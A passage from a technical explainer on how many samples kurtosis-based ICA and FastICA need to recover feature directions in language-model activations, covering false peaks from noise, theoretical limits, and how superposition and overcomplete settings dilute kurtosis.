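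Activations recorded from a language model aren't independent draws either, because tokens from one document share a topic and style, and web text contains many repeated passages. If a sample of a million activations contained only 100,000 distinct ones, each repeated ten times, the one-point kurtosis at 768 dimensions would be 5.9 instead of 0.59.

### When the highest peak is wrong

Real activations contain features as well as noise, and we might hope that a real feature always makes the higher peak. Auddy and Yuan proved that this fails when n is far below d². Their theorem assumes perfectly whitened data that follow the ICA model, with as many independent sources as dimensions. The absolute excess kurtosis of every source must lie between two fixed positive limits, and a moment slightly above the eighth must stay below another fixed limit. Under these conditions there are constants C₁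 and C₂ such that, whenever n ≤ C₁d²:

- with probability at least 1 − 1/d⁴, the sample kurtosis is wrong by at least 4 in some direction;
- with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows, the direction that maximises the sample kurtosis has an overlap of at most C₂ d^(−1/8) √(log d) with every source.

The overlap limit shrinks to zero as d grows, so the best-scoring direction ends up nearly at right angles to all d sources. This is possible because a direction in d dimensions can spread evenly over all the sources, overlapping each by only 1/√d.

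The one-activation argument makes both parts plausible. An activation is a mixture of all the sources, so its direction overlaps only slightly with any one of them. The error d²/n along that direction reaches 4 when n falls to d²/4, about 147,000 activations at d = 768.

More data helps, whereas a better optimiser would only find the wrong peak more reliably. Auddy and Yuan show that maximising the sample kurtosis recovers the sources when n is much larger than d². They also show that other estimates of kurtosis could in principle work with far fewer samples, but would require a prohibitive amount of computation.

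The theorem is weaker for language models than it first appears, because it describes what happens as d grows and the overlap limit shrinks very slowly. If C₂ were 1, the limit would be 1.12 at 768 dimensions, which rules out nothing (overlap can't exceed 1), and it would still be 0.66 at a million dimensions. The theorem also applies only to the highest peak. Auddy and Yuan note that the sample kurtosis can have many more peaks than there are sources, and some of the lower ones may lie close to real sources. A search that stopped at one of those would find a source even if the highest peak were far from all of them.

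Rare features also fit poorly with the assumption of fixed limits. A feature that is on for one token in a thousand has an excess kurtosis of 995 and an eighth moment of about a billion. Its peak is higher than the one-activation peaks once 995 exceeds d²/n, which takes only about 600 activations at d = 768. A sample that small would usually contain the feature once or not at all, so the practical limit is how often the feature occurs. But if the feature supplies only a tenth of the variance along its direction, its excess kurtosis falls to about 10, and its peak is higher than the one-activation peaks only above 59,000 activations. If it supplies a hundredth, this takes 5.9 million. These sample sizes are minimums, because noise can produce peaks higher than d²/n.

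### What the histogram of pure noise can look like

One extreme score is enough to fool kurtosis, but bending the whole histogram of scores is harder. Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, worked out when it can happen in pure Gaussian data, and found that it depends on the ratio of n to d:

- If d is vastly larger than n, some direction gives a histogram close to any shape we choose.
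- If n and d are comparable, some shapes become impossible, but various non-Gaussian ones remain.
- If n is vastly larger than d, every direction gives a histogram close to a bell curve.

In the first case, to give each of n activations a chosen score, we have to solve n linear equations in the d coordinates of the direction. A solution always exists when there are fewer activations than dimensions, but the direction must also have length one. In Gaussian data, the shortest solution has a squared length of about n/(d − n) times the mean square of the chosen scores. If this is below 1, we can bring the length up to one by adding a vector at right angles to every activation, which leaves the scores unchanged.

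At n = d/2, the solution fits for any set of scores whose mean square is at most 1. So with 384 noise activations in 768 dimensions, we could find one direction that seems to split them into two tight clusters and another that looks like a clean on/off feature. Two-dimensional plots can mislead in the same way. Radojicic and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Pires and Branco that when d is at least n − 1, any arrangement of n points we choose matches some two-dimensional view of the data, up to stretching, shearing and shifting.

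Bickel and colleagues found one exception, where we allow only directions that use a few of the d coordinates. The histograms along these directions all become Gaussian as n and d grow together. ICA does not limit its directions this way, and Bickel and colleagues warn that without such a limit, projection pursuit on a small sample "may detect an apparent structure that has no statistical significance".

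In *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions*, Montanari and Zhou (2022) calculated exactly how far the scores of pure noise can be from a bell curve when n and d are comparable. They used the Wasserstein distance, the root-mean-square distance the scores would have to move to form a bell curve. For large samples, the greatest distance in any direction is √(d/n). At d = 768, that is 0.88 with 1,000 activations and 0.028 with a million. This maximum occurs along the first principal component of the noise, where the scores still follow a bell curve but a wider one, a difference that whitening removes.

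A distribution can be a tiny Wasserstein distance from a Gaussian and still have a large kurtosis. Moving one score out of n from near zero to √d changes the distribution by a distance of about √(d/n), which is the most allowed. With 100,000 activations in 768 dimensions, a direction through one of them has an excess kurtosis of 5.9, but its histogram is a bell curve with a single stray point almost 28 standard deviations out.

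Most language-model work uses log-cosh as its contrast. The slope of log-cosh never exceeds 1, so its average can't change by more than the Wasserstein distance. With a million activations in 768 dimensions, pure noise can shift that average by at most about 0.03, whereas an on/off feature that is on for 1% of tokens shifts it by 0.28. With only 1,000 activations, a direction through a single activation shifts it by about 0.24, nearly as much as the feature does. Under log-cosh, noise stops looking like a strong feature once n is many times d, whereas under kurtosis n has to be large compared with d². Even with that much data, a search may not find the real features, and features with weak contrast can still fall below the noise limit.

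Montanari and Zhou also proved that once n exceeds d, no direction in pure noise can limit the scores to a few exact values. We can choose a direction at right angles to d − 1 activations, so that they all score zero, but the other scores will spread out. With a million activations in 768 dimensions, fewer than 0.1% can share a score this way. A perfectly clean on/off feature would give nearly all tokens the same score, though noise and interference blur real features.

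Some odd-looking directions may exist that no practical algorithm can find. In *Algorithmic Threshold for High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) identified which histograms Lipschitz algorithms can find in pure noise. This class includes many gradient-based methods. A small change in the data changes such an algorithm's output by a proportionately small amount, however large the dimension.

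The answer is simplest when only the size of each score matters, not its sign. A random walk in continuous time from 0 to 1 ends with a Gaussian distribution if its volatility σ stays at 1. If σ can vary with the path so far, the walk can produce other distributions. In the limit, the histograms that Lipschitz algorithms can reach are those the walk can produce while the average of (σ − 1)² stays at or below d/n at every moment. At 768 dimensions, d/n is 0.77 for 1,000 activations and 0.0008 for a million, so the reachable histograms get closer to a Gaussian as the number of activations grows.

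Huang and colleagues treat a histogram outside this set as a sign of real structure. Their result for maximising an average covers bounded contrast functions, such as the Gaussian-shaped one, but not the fourth power.

Mukherjee, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar (2023), in *Wasserstein Projection Pursuit of Non-Gaussian Signals*, proved a positive result for data that do contain structure. If d/n is small enough, the sample's Wasserstein distance from a bell curve is close to the true distance in every direction at once, so a direction that looks strongly non-Gaussian by this measure really is. How small d/n must be depends on how heavy the tails of the data are, which is a drawback for rare features. Their method also requires maximising a function with many peaks, and they leave finding an efficient way to do this to future work.

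### False clusters and smaller search spaces

A search for low kurtosis, which tends to find clusters, fails in a different way. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (Grozavescu and Girolami, 2026) studies data in which the signal occupies a small subspace and every direction perpendicular to it contains only Gaussian noise.

Excess kurtosis cannot fall below −2, and it reaches −2 only when half the scores take one value and half take another. Grozavescu and Girolami proved that if n is even and there are at least n − 1 noise dimensions, some direction of pure noise reaches exactly −2, again because there are enough coordinates to solve for the desired scores. If the signal subspace has at most n − 2 dimensions, no direction within it reaches −2, so the search selects noise over the real clusters. With more data, noise no longer reaches exactly −2, but shallower false minima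 remain, and they deepen as the number of noise dimensions grows.

These results are for negative kurtosis. Rare features have positive kurtosis, where noise is a greater problem because a single extreme score can make the kurtosis high, while an excess kurtosis near −2 requires almost every score to lie near one of two values. With 10,000 activations of pure noise in 768 dimensions, no direction can have an excess kurtosis of −2, but a direction through a single activation still has an excess kurtosis of 59.

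The proposed remedy is to search fewer dimensions. Adding independent Gaussian noise to a signal direction only moves its excess kurtosis toward zero, so with unlimited data the best direction lies in the signal subspace. Restricting the search to that subspace therefore doesn't exclude the best direction, and how many samples are enough then depends mainly on the dimension of the subspace instead of the full dimension. Splitting the sample can show that a direction is false, but it doesn't help the search find the true one.

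Grozavescu and Girolami measured how strong a signal had to be for recovery when searching within the known signal subspace and when estimating that subspace by PCA. With 1,024 dimensions and 4,096 samples, the search in the known subspace needed a signal gain of 0.92, while PCA needed 2.2. With 32 dimensions and 262,144 samples, PCA needed only 0.22, compared with 0.49 for the known subspace. The crossover point between the two methods isn't a general rule, because it moved by two orders of magnitude when the researchers changed which direction had the largest variance.

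Noise dilutes positive kurtosis in the same way, so a smaller search space should also help with rare features. Within a subspace of k dimensions, a direction through one of n activations has an excess kurtosis of about k²/n. Cutting 768 dimensions to 100 would lower this kurtosis from 590 to 10 with 1,000 activations, and from 0.59 to 0.01 with a million. In a language model, however, nobody knows the signal subspace in advance, so researchers usually keep the leading principal components instead. This can discard rare features.

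## How many samples does FastICA need to find a real direction?

A real feature can be hard to find even when it makes the highest peak in the sample kurtosis, because FastICA usually starts from a random direction that barely overlaps with any feature and has to reach the peak from there. For features of moderate kurtosis in d dimensions, the best possible method needs on the order of d samples, the best known efficient methods need about d², and FastICA from a random start needs between d³ and d⁴. In 100 dimensions, that is 100, 10,000, and 1 million to 100 million samples, each multiplied by a constant that depends on the data.

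### The limit for any method

Auddy and Yuan measure the error of an estimated direction by the sine of its angle to the true source. Under the assumptions of their theorem on false peaks (d independent sources of moderate kurtosis), no method can guarantee an average error below a constant times √(d/n) from n samples, so an error of ε takes at least about d/ε² samples. For an error of 0.1 (an overlap of 0.995), that is 100d. The limit is the same however much computation a method uses, even if the sources have tails as thin as a Gaussian's.

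They also constructed a method that reaches this limit. It uses a grid of up to 9^d directions, so that every possible direction is close to one on the grid. Along each grid direction, it estimates the average fourth power of the scores with a formula that limits the influence of extreme values. It does this instead of using the sample kurtosis, which is badly wrong in some direction when n is far below d². It then looks for the d perpendicular directions, and their kurtoses, that best fit all the estimates.

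With n samples in d dimensions, the error of this method is at most a constant times √(d/n) once n exceeds a constant times d. A sample of order d therefore contains enough information to locate the sources. But in 768 dimensions, the method could have to search a grid of about 10⁷³³ directions, which is computationally infeasible.

### The limit for efficient methods

Researchers study polynomials of the data to find out how few samples a practical algorithm could need. A polynomial here is a sum of products of the recorded numbers, and its degree is the largest number of factors in any one product. For example, the sample kurtosis along a fixed direction has degree 4. Many efficient algorithms amount to low-degree polynomials, including those that find a matrix's leading eigenvector by repeated multiplication. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) surveys this framework,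 which measures the difficulty of a statistical task by the lowest degree of polynomial that solves it.

Auddy and Yuan proved that polynomials of degree up to a constant times log d cannot reliably estimate the sources when n is below a constant times d²/(log d)¹⁰. Their proof compares two mixing matrices whose source directions differ by as much as 45°. Below that sample size, no low-degree polynomial takes clearly different values under the two matrices. If a low-degree polynomial could accurately estimate a source direction, it would give a polynomial that does, so none can. The theorem describes what happens as d grows and gives no usable number for a real network, because at d = 768, (log d)¹⁰ is about 170 million, far more than d².

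Extending this limit from low-degree polynomials to all efficient algorithms requires a conjecture that is false in its general form. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted one version with an example based on decoding error-correcting codes. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Songtao Mao, 2026) then refuted the standard version. Neither counterexample gives a better algorithm for ICA, but they mean that the d² limit is evidence, not proof, that no efficient algorithm can succeed with fewer samples.

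For ICA, there is also an exception in which lattice basis reduction can recover a hidden direction exactly from only d + 1 samples, if the source takes a few exact values and the data contain no noise along that direction (Mao and Wein, 2021, *Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace*). The algorithm fails under ordinary noise, so it is unlikely to help with features in a real network, where interference blurs the scores.

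### Rare features can need far fewer

Mao and Wein also analysed a method that works on noisy sources and needs no starting direction. The data have one hidden direction v and are Gaussian in all the others. For whitened data, the method computes the matrix

M = average of (‖x‖² − d + 1) xxᵀ − 3I

and returns the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. If the feature is rare, the activations on which it is strong are slightly longer than the rest, so they get more weight in the average. Multiplying out the terms shows that with unlimited data M = κvvᵀ, where κ is the excess kurtosis along v, and the eigenvector is exactly v. In a finite sample, random errors add a matrix of size roughly d/√n. The signal exceeds them once n is larger than about d²/κ².

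Mao and Wein proved a precise version for a source that is Gaussian on a share p of samples and zero on the rest. Its excess kurtosis is 3/p − 3. Up to logarithmic factors, the method succeeds when n is well above both d²p² and d, and low-degree polynomials fail when n is well below d²p². For a feature that is on for 1% of tokens in 1,000 dimensions, d²p² is only 100, so d sets the requirement at about 1,000 samples, whereas d² would be a million. This is consistent with the d² limit for ICA, which assumes kurtoses that stay within fixed bounds as d grows.

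The saving depends on the feature supplying all the variance along its direction. If it supplies only a share r, the excess kurtosis along that direction falls to r²κ, and d²/κ² rises by a factor of 1/r⁴, which is 10,000 when r = 0.1. The method can also fail when a network has many features. With d sources of equal kurtosis, M is a multiple of the identity, so every direction is an eigenvector.

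### FastICA on one hidden direction

FastICA, the algorithm that most people actually run, does much worse than these limits. Ricci and colleagues tested it on artificial data of the form

x = S(√β ν v + z)

Here z is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each dimension, v is the hidden direction, and ν is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The number β sets the signal strength, and the matrix S whitens the data. After whitening, variances and correlations contain no information about v. The scores along v form two noisy clusters, while the scores along any direction perpendicular to v are exactly Gaussian. The main experiments used β = 15, which makes the excess kurtosis along v about −1.76.

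The average contrast along a direction w depends only on the overlap α between w and v, and can be written as a series in powers of α. The information exponent is the lowest power, above zero, that has a nonzero coefficient. In this model it is 4:

- The first and third powers vanish because the source is symmetric. They would also vanish for a lopsided source, because the standard contrasts are symmetric.
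- The second power vanishes because whitening gives every direction the same variance.
- The fourth power survives because the source has nonzero excess kurtosis.

The fourth-power contrast is given by κα⁴, the formula for the kurtosis of a mixture. A random start has an overlap α of about 1/√d, so α⁴ is about 1/d², or less than two millionths in 768 dimensions. The contrast is almost flat there because its slope is proportional to α³. Ricci and colleagues call the time an algorithm spends in this flat region the search phase.

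Their main theorem bounds the squared overlap after a single FastICA step from a random start.

| Number of samples | Squared overlap after one step |
|---|---|
| From d² to d³ | at most of order 1/d, as for a random direction |
| Between d³ and d⁴ | at most of order n/d⁴ |
| Of order d⁴ | close to 1 |

With fewer than d³ samples, the sampling error in the update along v is larger than the signal, so the step returns effectively a new random direction. Between d³ and d⁴, the signal is larger than the error along v but smaller than the combined error in the other d − 1 directions. The overlap can then improve on a random start, but its bound still shrinks to zero as d grows. At d⁴, the signal is larger than all the errors combined, and one step finds the direction almost perfectly.

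Experiments in 50 dimensions showed the same pattern. Each run started at an overlap of 1/√50, or 0.14, and used a fresh batch of samples for every step. With d² = 2,500 samples per batch, the overlap stayed near 0.14 through four steps. With d⁴ = 6.25 million, FastICA recovered the direction within a few steps. With d^3.2, about 273,000, recovery was slower and results varied widely between runs. The pattern was the same in 25 dimensions when every step reused one batch, as in ordinary FastICA.

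Ricci and colleagues summarise their result as a requirement of at least d⁴ samples, which is the number needed to find the direction in the first step. FastICA normally takes many steps, so we also need to know when a small gain in the first step can build up into finding the direction.

### A signal-to-noise estimate

A heuristic calculation gives rough values for both thresholds and shows how they depend on kurtosis. It assumes the fourth-power contrast, one hidden direction whose excess kurtosis has absolute value κ, and a fresh batch of n samples for each step.

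With unlimited data, the FastICA update is pure signal, a vector of length κα³ pointing along v. In practice, the program averages x(w·x)³ over n activations, which adds random error. Each coordinate of x(w·x)³ has a variance of about 15, the average sixth power of a standard Gaussian variable. Averaging over n samples divides this variance by n, so the noise across all d coordinates is a vector of length about √(15d/n).

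If the noise is much longer than the signal, the new overlap is roughly the ratio of the two:

new α ≈ κα³ / √(15d/n)

The overlap grows if the new α is larger than the old one, which requires κα² > √(15d/n). At a typical start α² = 1/d, so this becomes

n > 15d³/κ²

To find the direction in a single step, the signal itself has to be longer than the noise. This requires κα³ > √(15d/n), which at the same start becomes

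n > 15d⁴/κ²

The table gives both thresholds for 100 dimensions.

| Size of the excess kurtosis | Samples for the overlap to grow | Samples for one-step recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.75 million | 375 million |
| 10 | 150,000 | 15 million |
| 95 | 1,700 | 166,000 |

The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the kurtosis, so a feature with ten times the kurtosis needs a hundredth of the samples. This estimate is unreliable for very rare features. With κ = 995, it puts the threshold for growth at 15 samples, but most sets of 15 samples would not contain the feature.

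Once the overlap starts to grow, it grows quickly, because each step cubes it. In 100 dimensions, with four times the samples needed for it to grow, the overlap would go from 0.1 to about 0.2, then 0.83, then nearly 1. Three batches of this size contain about an eighth of the samples needed for one-step recovery. For an algorithm that can take many steps, d³ is therefore a better guide than d⁴ to the number of samples needed.

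The estimate also fits the experiments in 50 dimensions. These used the Gaussian-shaped contrast, for which the same calculation replaces 15 with about 25, so the overlap should grow when batches have more than about 1 million samples. At 6.25 million, the overlap is predicted to go from 0.14 to 0.33 to 0.98, which matches recovery within a few steps. At 273,000, the overlap would shrink if only the signal affected it. But random errors also change it by about 0.14 per step in either direction, and if it reaches about 0.2 by chance, it starts to grow. This would explain why those runs were slow and varied so much.

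The factor of 15 applies to data whitened with the true covariance matrix. ICA programs usually whiten with the sample covariance, which cancels part of the error and lowers the 15 to 6. The √(6d/n) used earlier for the noise around a single activation comes from this 6. The lower factor divides the sample counts above by 2.5 but leaves the powers of d unchanged.

### Why random restarts don't solve the problem

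Users often run FastICA from several random starts. A start with k times the typical overlap lowers the threshold for growth by a factor of k⁴. The best of 1,000 random starts has an overlap of about 3.3/√d with a given direction, which lowers the threshold by a factor of about 3.3⁴, or 120.

However, more restarts soon stop helping. Auddy and Yuan show that with L random starts, the largest overlap between a start and a source is only of order √((log d + log L)/d). Keeping this overlap from shrinking as d grows would take exponentially many starts in d. A practical number of restarts can reduce the constant in front of d³, but the number of samples needed still grows with d at almost the same rate.

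### Algorithms that need fewer samples

FastICA struggles partly because it discards its previous direction. The regularisation term removes the part of the update that points along the current direction w, so when noise dominates the update, the algorithm loses whatever overlap it had with the real direction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method for training neural networks, adds a small correction to the current direction, so it can accumulate a weak signal over many steps.

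Ricci and colleagues considered online SGD, which takes one step per sample and never reuses one. They applied an earlier theorem about learning with an information exponent and found that online SGD recovers the hidden direction from slightly more than d³ samples (of order d³ log² d) but fails with far fewer than d³. In their model, plain online SGD therefore needs fewer samples than FastICA needs for one-step recovery.

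They then reduced the requirement to d² by smoothing the contrast. Smoothed SGD averages the contrast over many directions at a set angle from w, instead of evaluating it only at w. The best angle is wide, so in 100 dimensions the averaged directions have an overlap of only about 0.3 with w. Averaging over such distant directions picks up signal from outside the flat region around a random start.

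Smoothing works only if the contrast function has the right form. The standard Gaussian-shaped and log-cosh contrasts depend on the variance of the scores as well as their kurtosis. After whitening, the variance carries no information on average but still adds noise at each sample, so smoothing does not improve on d³. The contrast that needs only order d² samples is y⁴ − 6y² + 3, whose average over whitened data is exactly the excess kurtosis. In a simulation with 40 dimensions, smoothed SGD with this contrast recovered the direction after order d² samples, while plain SGD with the Gaussian-shaped contrast needed order d³.

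Ricci and colleagues point out that in practice one generally can't match the contrast to the data, though kurtosis happens to fit their model. Kurtosis has a further drawback for language models, because it is the contrast that outliers distort most.

Auddy and Yuan kept FastICA and replaced its random start. Their procedure has four steps:

1. For each activation, multiply every pair of coordinates, which gives d² products, and compute the covariance matrix of these products. Subtract the part that Gaussian data would produce. Each source then contributes one term, in proportion to its excess kurtosis.
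2. Do this separately on two halves of the sample. Use the d leading directions from one half to filter noise out of the matrix from the other half.
3. Combine the filtered entries with random weights into a d × d matrix, and repeat with at least a constant times d² sets of weights. The weights make one source stand out even if all the sources have the same kurtosis.
4. Start FastICA from the leading singular vector of the combination with the largest singular value.

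Once n exceeds a constant times d², this start has, with high probability, an overlap of at least 0.97 with one of the sources. FastICA then reduces the error to order √(d/n), the best order any method can achieve, in a number of steps proportional to log d. Deflation finds the remaining sources with the same accuracy. The result also holds when the covariance is unknown, as long as half the sample is used for whitening and the other half for everything else.

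Computing a covariance in the first step, instead of a plain average of products, avoids an error of order √(d³/n) that would raise the requirement to d³ samples. The procedure needs a lot of memory, however, because the matrix has d² rows and d² columns. At d = 768 that is about 350 billion entries if the program stores them all.

The simplest way to need fewer samples is to search fewer dimensions. In *Reduce and Conquer*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt studied the common practice of running FastICA only on the leading principal components. They designed a model in which the non-Gaussian direction lies in the subspace spanned by these components, and proved that FastICA then finds it with a number of samples linear in the original dimension. This result requires the size of the subspace to stay fixed as the original dimension grows, but they report that users often keep a quarter of the dimensions.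 By the rough estimate above, keeping a quarter would divide the threshold for growth by 64 but leave it proportional to d³.

### The test on ImageNet

To see whether real data are as hard as the model, Ricci and colleagues ran FastICA on random patches from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. They varied the patch size and averaged over twenty random starts. They measured the contrast on separate test images, so a direction that looked non-Gaussian only in the training sample would not count as a success. With n = 2d samples, the contrast hardly moved from its starting value. With n = 2d², FastICA found a clearly non-Gaussian direction from the start, much sooner than the theorem suggests.

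Two explanations failed when tested. One was that real images have lopsided distributions, unlike the symmetric source in the model, which would give an information exponent of 3 and make the search easier. But FastICA's contrasts are symmetric, so they cannot detect lopsidedness. A test confirmed this with a source that equals 0 half of the time, −1 a third of the time and 2 otherwise. This source is lopsided but has an excess kurtosis of exactly zero, and FastICA did not detect it.

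Heavy tails were the other possible explanation. Image sources roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. When the researchers gave the hidden source this distribution, the theorem still correctly described how many samples FastICA needed. But the heavier tails made the results vary more, and the researchers think this variation might contribute to the success at d² samples.

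They favour the explanation that images are more non-Gaussian than the model. To test this, they divided the average fourth power of the scores along directions found by FastICA by the average along random directions. This ratio is 2 in the model with a standard Laplace source. In images it tended towards a larger value, but it settled slowly as the patches grew, so the estimate is uncertain.

The rough estimate only partly supports this explanation. With the Gaussian-shaped contrast, growth at n = 2d² would require an excess kurtosis of about 35 in 100 dimensions if only one direction were non-Gaussian. But images contain many non-Gaussian directions, and FastICA can succeed by finding any of them. If 100 such directions were at right angles to each other, a random start would typically have an overlap of about 2.7/√d with the nearest one, which would lower the required kurtosis to about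 5. Many moderately non-Gaussian directions could therefore explain the result just as well as a few extreme ones.

### How far the theorem applies

The same reasoning applies to language models, which probably contain many features. A layer with hundreds of equally strong features gives FastICA hundreds of targets, so it could find one of them with far fewer samples than the theorem for a single direction implies. Finding a particular feature, or all of them, would still be harder.

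Theory for fitting several directions at once is still limited. *Learnability and Competition in High-Dimensional Multi-Component ICA* (Genç, Demir and Doğan, 2026) analyzes how online SGD does this while keeping the directions perpendicular. Estimates that start near different sources develop almost independently, but if two start near the same source, one has to turn away, which slows learning. Sources with larger higher moments, such as rare features, also require smaller steps. The paper's examples start from overlaps of 0.3, about eight times the typical overlap in 768 dimensions, so they only cover learning after the search phase.

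The theorem of Ricci and colleagues also assumes that the distribution along v, and therefore its kurtosis, stays the same as d grows. This assumption fits very rare features poorly. For a feature with an excess kurtosis of κ = 995 in d = 768 dimensions, κ is larger than d, so the factor of 1/κ² in the rough estimate more than cancels a factor of d². Interference can remove this advantage by reducing κ, since a 100-fold reduction multiplies the required number of samples by 10,000.

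The formal proof covers only one step, and only for even contrasts with bounded derivatives. This includes log-cosh but excludes the fourth power, although the rough estimate suggests the same powers of d for both. The theorem does not cover repeated steps on a single batch, which is how people normally run FastICA. The only evidence for that case is the simulation in 25 dimensions.

### The rates compared

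The table leaves out logarithmic factors and, except where a number appears, constants.

| Method | Samples needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, for an error of ε | d/ε² | proved; the known method that achieves it is too slow to run |
| Low-degree polynomials, moderate kurtosis | at least d² | proved for this class of methods only |
| Leading eigenvector of M, one feature on for a share p of samples | the larger of d²p² and d | proved for one direction in Gaussian noise |
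| FastICA with Auddy and Yuan's start | the larger of d² and d/ε² | proved for d independent sources of moderate kurtosis |
| Smoothed online SGD with the kurtosis contrast | d² | proved for one direction in Gaussian noise |
| Plain online SGD | d³ | proved for one direction in Gaussian noise |
| FastICA from a random start, for the overlap to grow | 15d³/κ² | heuristic; a theorem rules out any gain in one step far below d³ |
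| FastICA from a random start, for recovery in one step | d⁴, or about 15d⁴/κ² | d⁴ proved for one direction; the constant is heuristic |
| FastICA in a fixed number of leading principal components | d | proved if the direction lies in that subspace |

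## What goes wrong when activations do not fit the ICA model?

Most of the sample sizes above assume that the data contain either one hidden direction or at most d independent sources. Activations in a language model probably break these assumptions. A layer may hold more features than dimensions, and features often depend on each other. A few tokens produce enormous activations, and some features are too common or too gradual to have a high kurtosis. More data doesn't solve these problems, because they change which directions maximize kurtosis even with unlimited data.

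### How superposition dilutes kurtosis

Suppose that a layer holds m independent features of equal strength, with m larger than d, and that their directions spread evenly over the space. If each feature has variance 1, the total variance is m, which leaves m/d in each dimension. A feature supplies 1 of this along its own direction, so its share of the variance there is d/m. The rest comes from small overlaps with thousands of other features and is close to Gaussian. By the r²κ rule for diluted features, the excess kurtosis along the feature's direction falls from κ to about

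κ(d/m)²

Along a random direction, the excess kurtosis is about 3κ/m. The table gives both values for 768-dimensional activations whose features are each on for one token in a thousand (κ = 995).

| Features per dimension | Excess kurtosis along a feature | Along a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 995 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 249 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 62 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

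With four features per dimension, a feature still stands out, with a kurtosis of 62 against 1. The other features shift the peak away from the feature's true direction by less than a degree. A kurtosis search can therefore still find rare features under superposition, but it needs more data. The rough estimate for FastICA grows with 1/κ², which makes it 256 times larger here.

No arrangement of directions can avoid the dilution. *Superposition Without Interference* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) uses the Welch bound, which limits how far apart many directions can be. The squared overlaps among m directions in d dimensions, including each direction's overlap of 1 with itself, average at least 1/d. The variance along a feature's direction therefore averages at least m/d, as in the calculation above. Miller and colleagues also found that SAE features don't move towards right angles unless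 training penalises their overlaps. Features that overlap more than necessary dilute each other more than the table suggests.

### What FastICA returns when there are too many features

FastICA can return only d of these peaks, and it forces the directions it returns to be at right angles. This constraint does no harm when there are at most d sources, because whitening already puts the source directions at right angles. With more sources than dimensions, the source directions can't all be at right angles, so the constraint moves components away from their features.

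Deflation, which finds components one at a time, starts well and then gets worse. Once it has found k components, it can search only the remaining d − k dimensions. A typical feature has a fraction 1 − k/d of its squared length in those dimensions, so its overlap with any remaining direction is at most √(1 − k/d). In the example with four features per dimension, the largest possible overlap falls to 0.71 halfway through the 768 components, and the feature's contribution to the kurtosis falls from 62 to 16. After 90% of the components have been found, the largest possible overlap is 0.32 and the contribution is 0.6, less than the kurtosis of a random direction. Only about the first 150 components could reach an overlap of 0.9 with a typical feature.

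Parallel fitting spreads the error from forcing directions to be orthogonal evenly across all of them. If its 768 directions started exactly on 768 randomly placed features, making them orthogonal again would reduce the average overlap between each direction and its feature to about 0.85. With 192 directions, the average would be about 0.97. Fitting fewer components than dimensions should therefore give more accurate directions, but it would find fewer features.

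### Overcomplete ICA

Some versions of ICA allow more sources than dimensions and don't require the directions to be at right angles. In principle, the directions are still unique in this overcomplete case. Wang and Seigal (2026), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, recount that if no source is Gaussian, the mixing matrix is unique as long as no two of its columns lie on the same line. They then show that if one source is Gaussian, a mixing matrix with no special structure is still unique for up to d(d − 1)/2 sources, where d is the number of dimensions, but stops being unique almost immediately above that. At 768 dimensions, this limit is 294,528 sources.

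Their smallest counterexample has three sources in two dimensions. If one source is Gaussian, a mixture with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) can produce exactly the same data as one with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2). The third direction is ambiguous because some of the Gaussian variation can move from one source to another without changing the data.

When there are more features than dimensions, knowing every feature's direction doesn't tell us which features are on for a given token. With 3,072 features in 768 dimensions, each activation gives 768 equations for 3,072 unknown strengths. We would also have to assume that only a few features are on at once, which sparse autoencoders do from the start.

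Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues (2019), in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP*, introduced one of the more practical algorithms, OverICA. It works in two steps:

1. Choose a vector t, weight each activation x by exp(t·x), and compute the covariance of the weighted data. Under the ICA model, this covariance is a weighted sum of the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ, one for each source direction. Changing t changes the weights but not the matrices, so enough choices of t reveal the space that these matrices span.
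2. Search that space for a matrix of the form aaᵀ, which gives a source direction. The search is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem without false peaks. Repeat it to find the other directions.

The second step can fail if there are too many sources, because the search may end at a matrix that doesn't correspond to any of them. Podosinnikova and colleagues proved that, given the exact space, this step finds a true direction with high probability when the number of sources is below about 2d log d. Based on simulations, they conjectured that the real limit is d²/4. At 768 dimensions these limits are about 10,000 and 147,000. The proof assumes randomly placed directions, and its result is asymptotic in d.

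They tested the limit in only 10 to 50 dimensions. Their finite-sample test mixed 30 sources into 15 dimensions and used up to 210,000 samples. They also fitted 150 components to 6.76 million image patches of 49 pixels each, which took about two hours on a laptop. The sources in the finite-sample test were uniformly distributed and so had no tails, whereas rare features have very heavy ones. If t has length one, a token 32 standard deviations out along t would get about 10¹⁴ times the weight of an average token. A shorter t would reduce this imbalance but also make the weighted covariances nearly identical.

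Computation is less of an obstacle than it used to be. FOOBI, an earlier overcomplete algorithm, needs memory that grows with d⁴m² for m features in d dimensions, while OverICA needs memory that grows with md². For 3,072 features in 768 dimensions, FOOBI would have to store about 3 × 10¹⁸ numbers and OverICA about 1.8 billion. Nobody yet knows how many samples the overcomplete problem requires in general, and Wang and Seigal leave that question to future work.

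In ICA Lens' *Future projects*, Liu and Han suggest a simpler way past the limit of d components: fitting ordinary ICA separately on different collections of text and comparing the results. A narrow collection, such as computer code, probably uses fewer of the model's features, so each fit would also have less dilution. Each fit would still force its own components to be at right angles to each other.

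### Would clean neurons make ICA's job easier?

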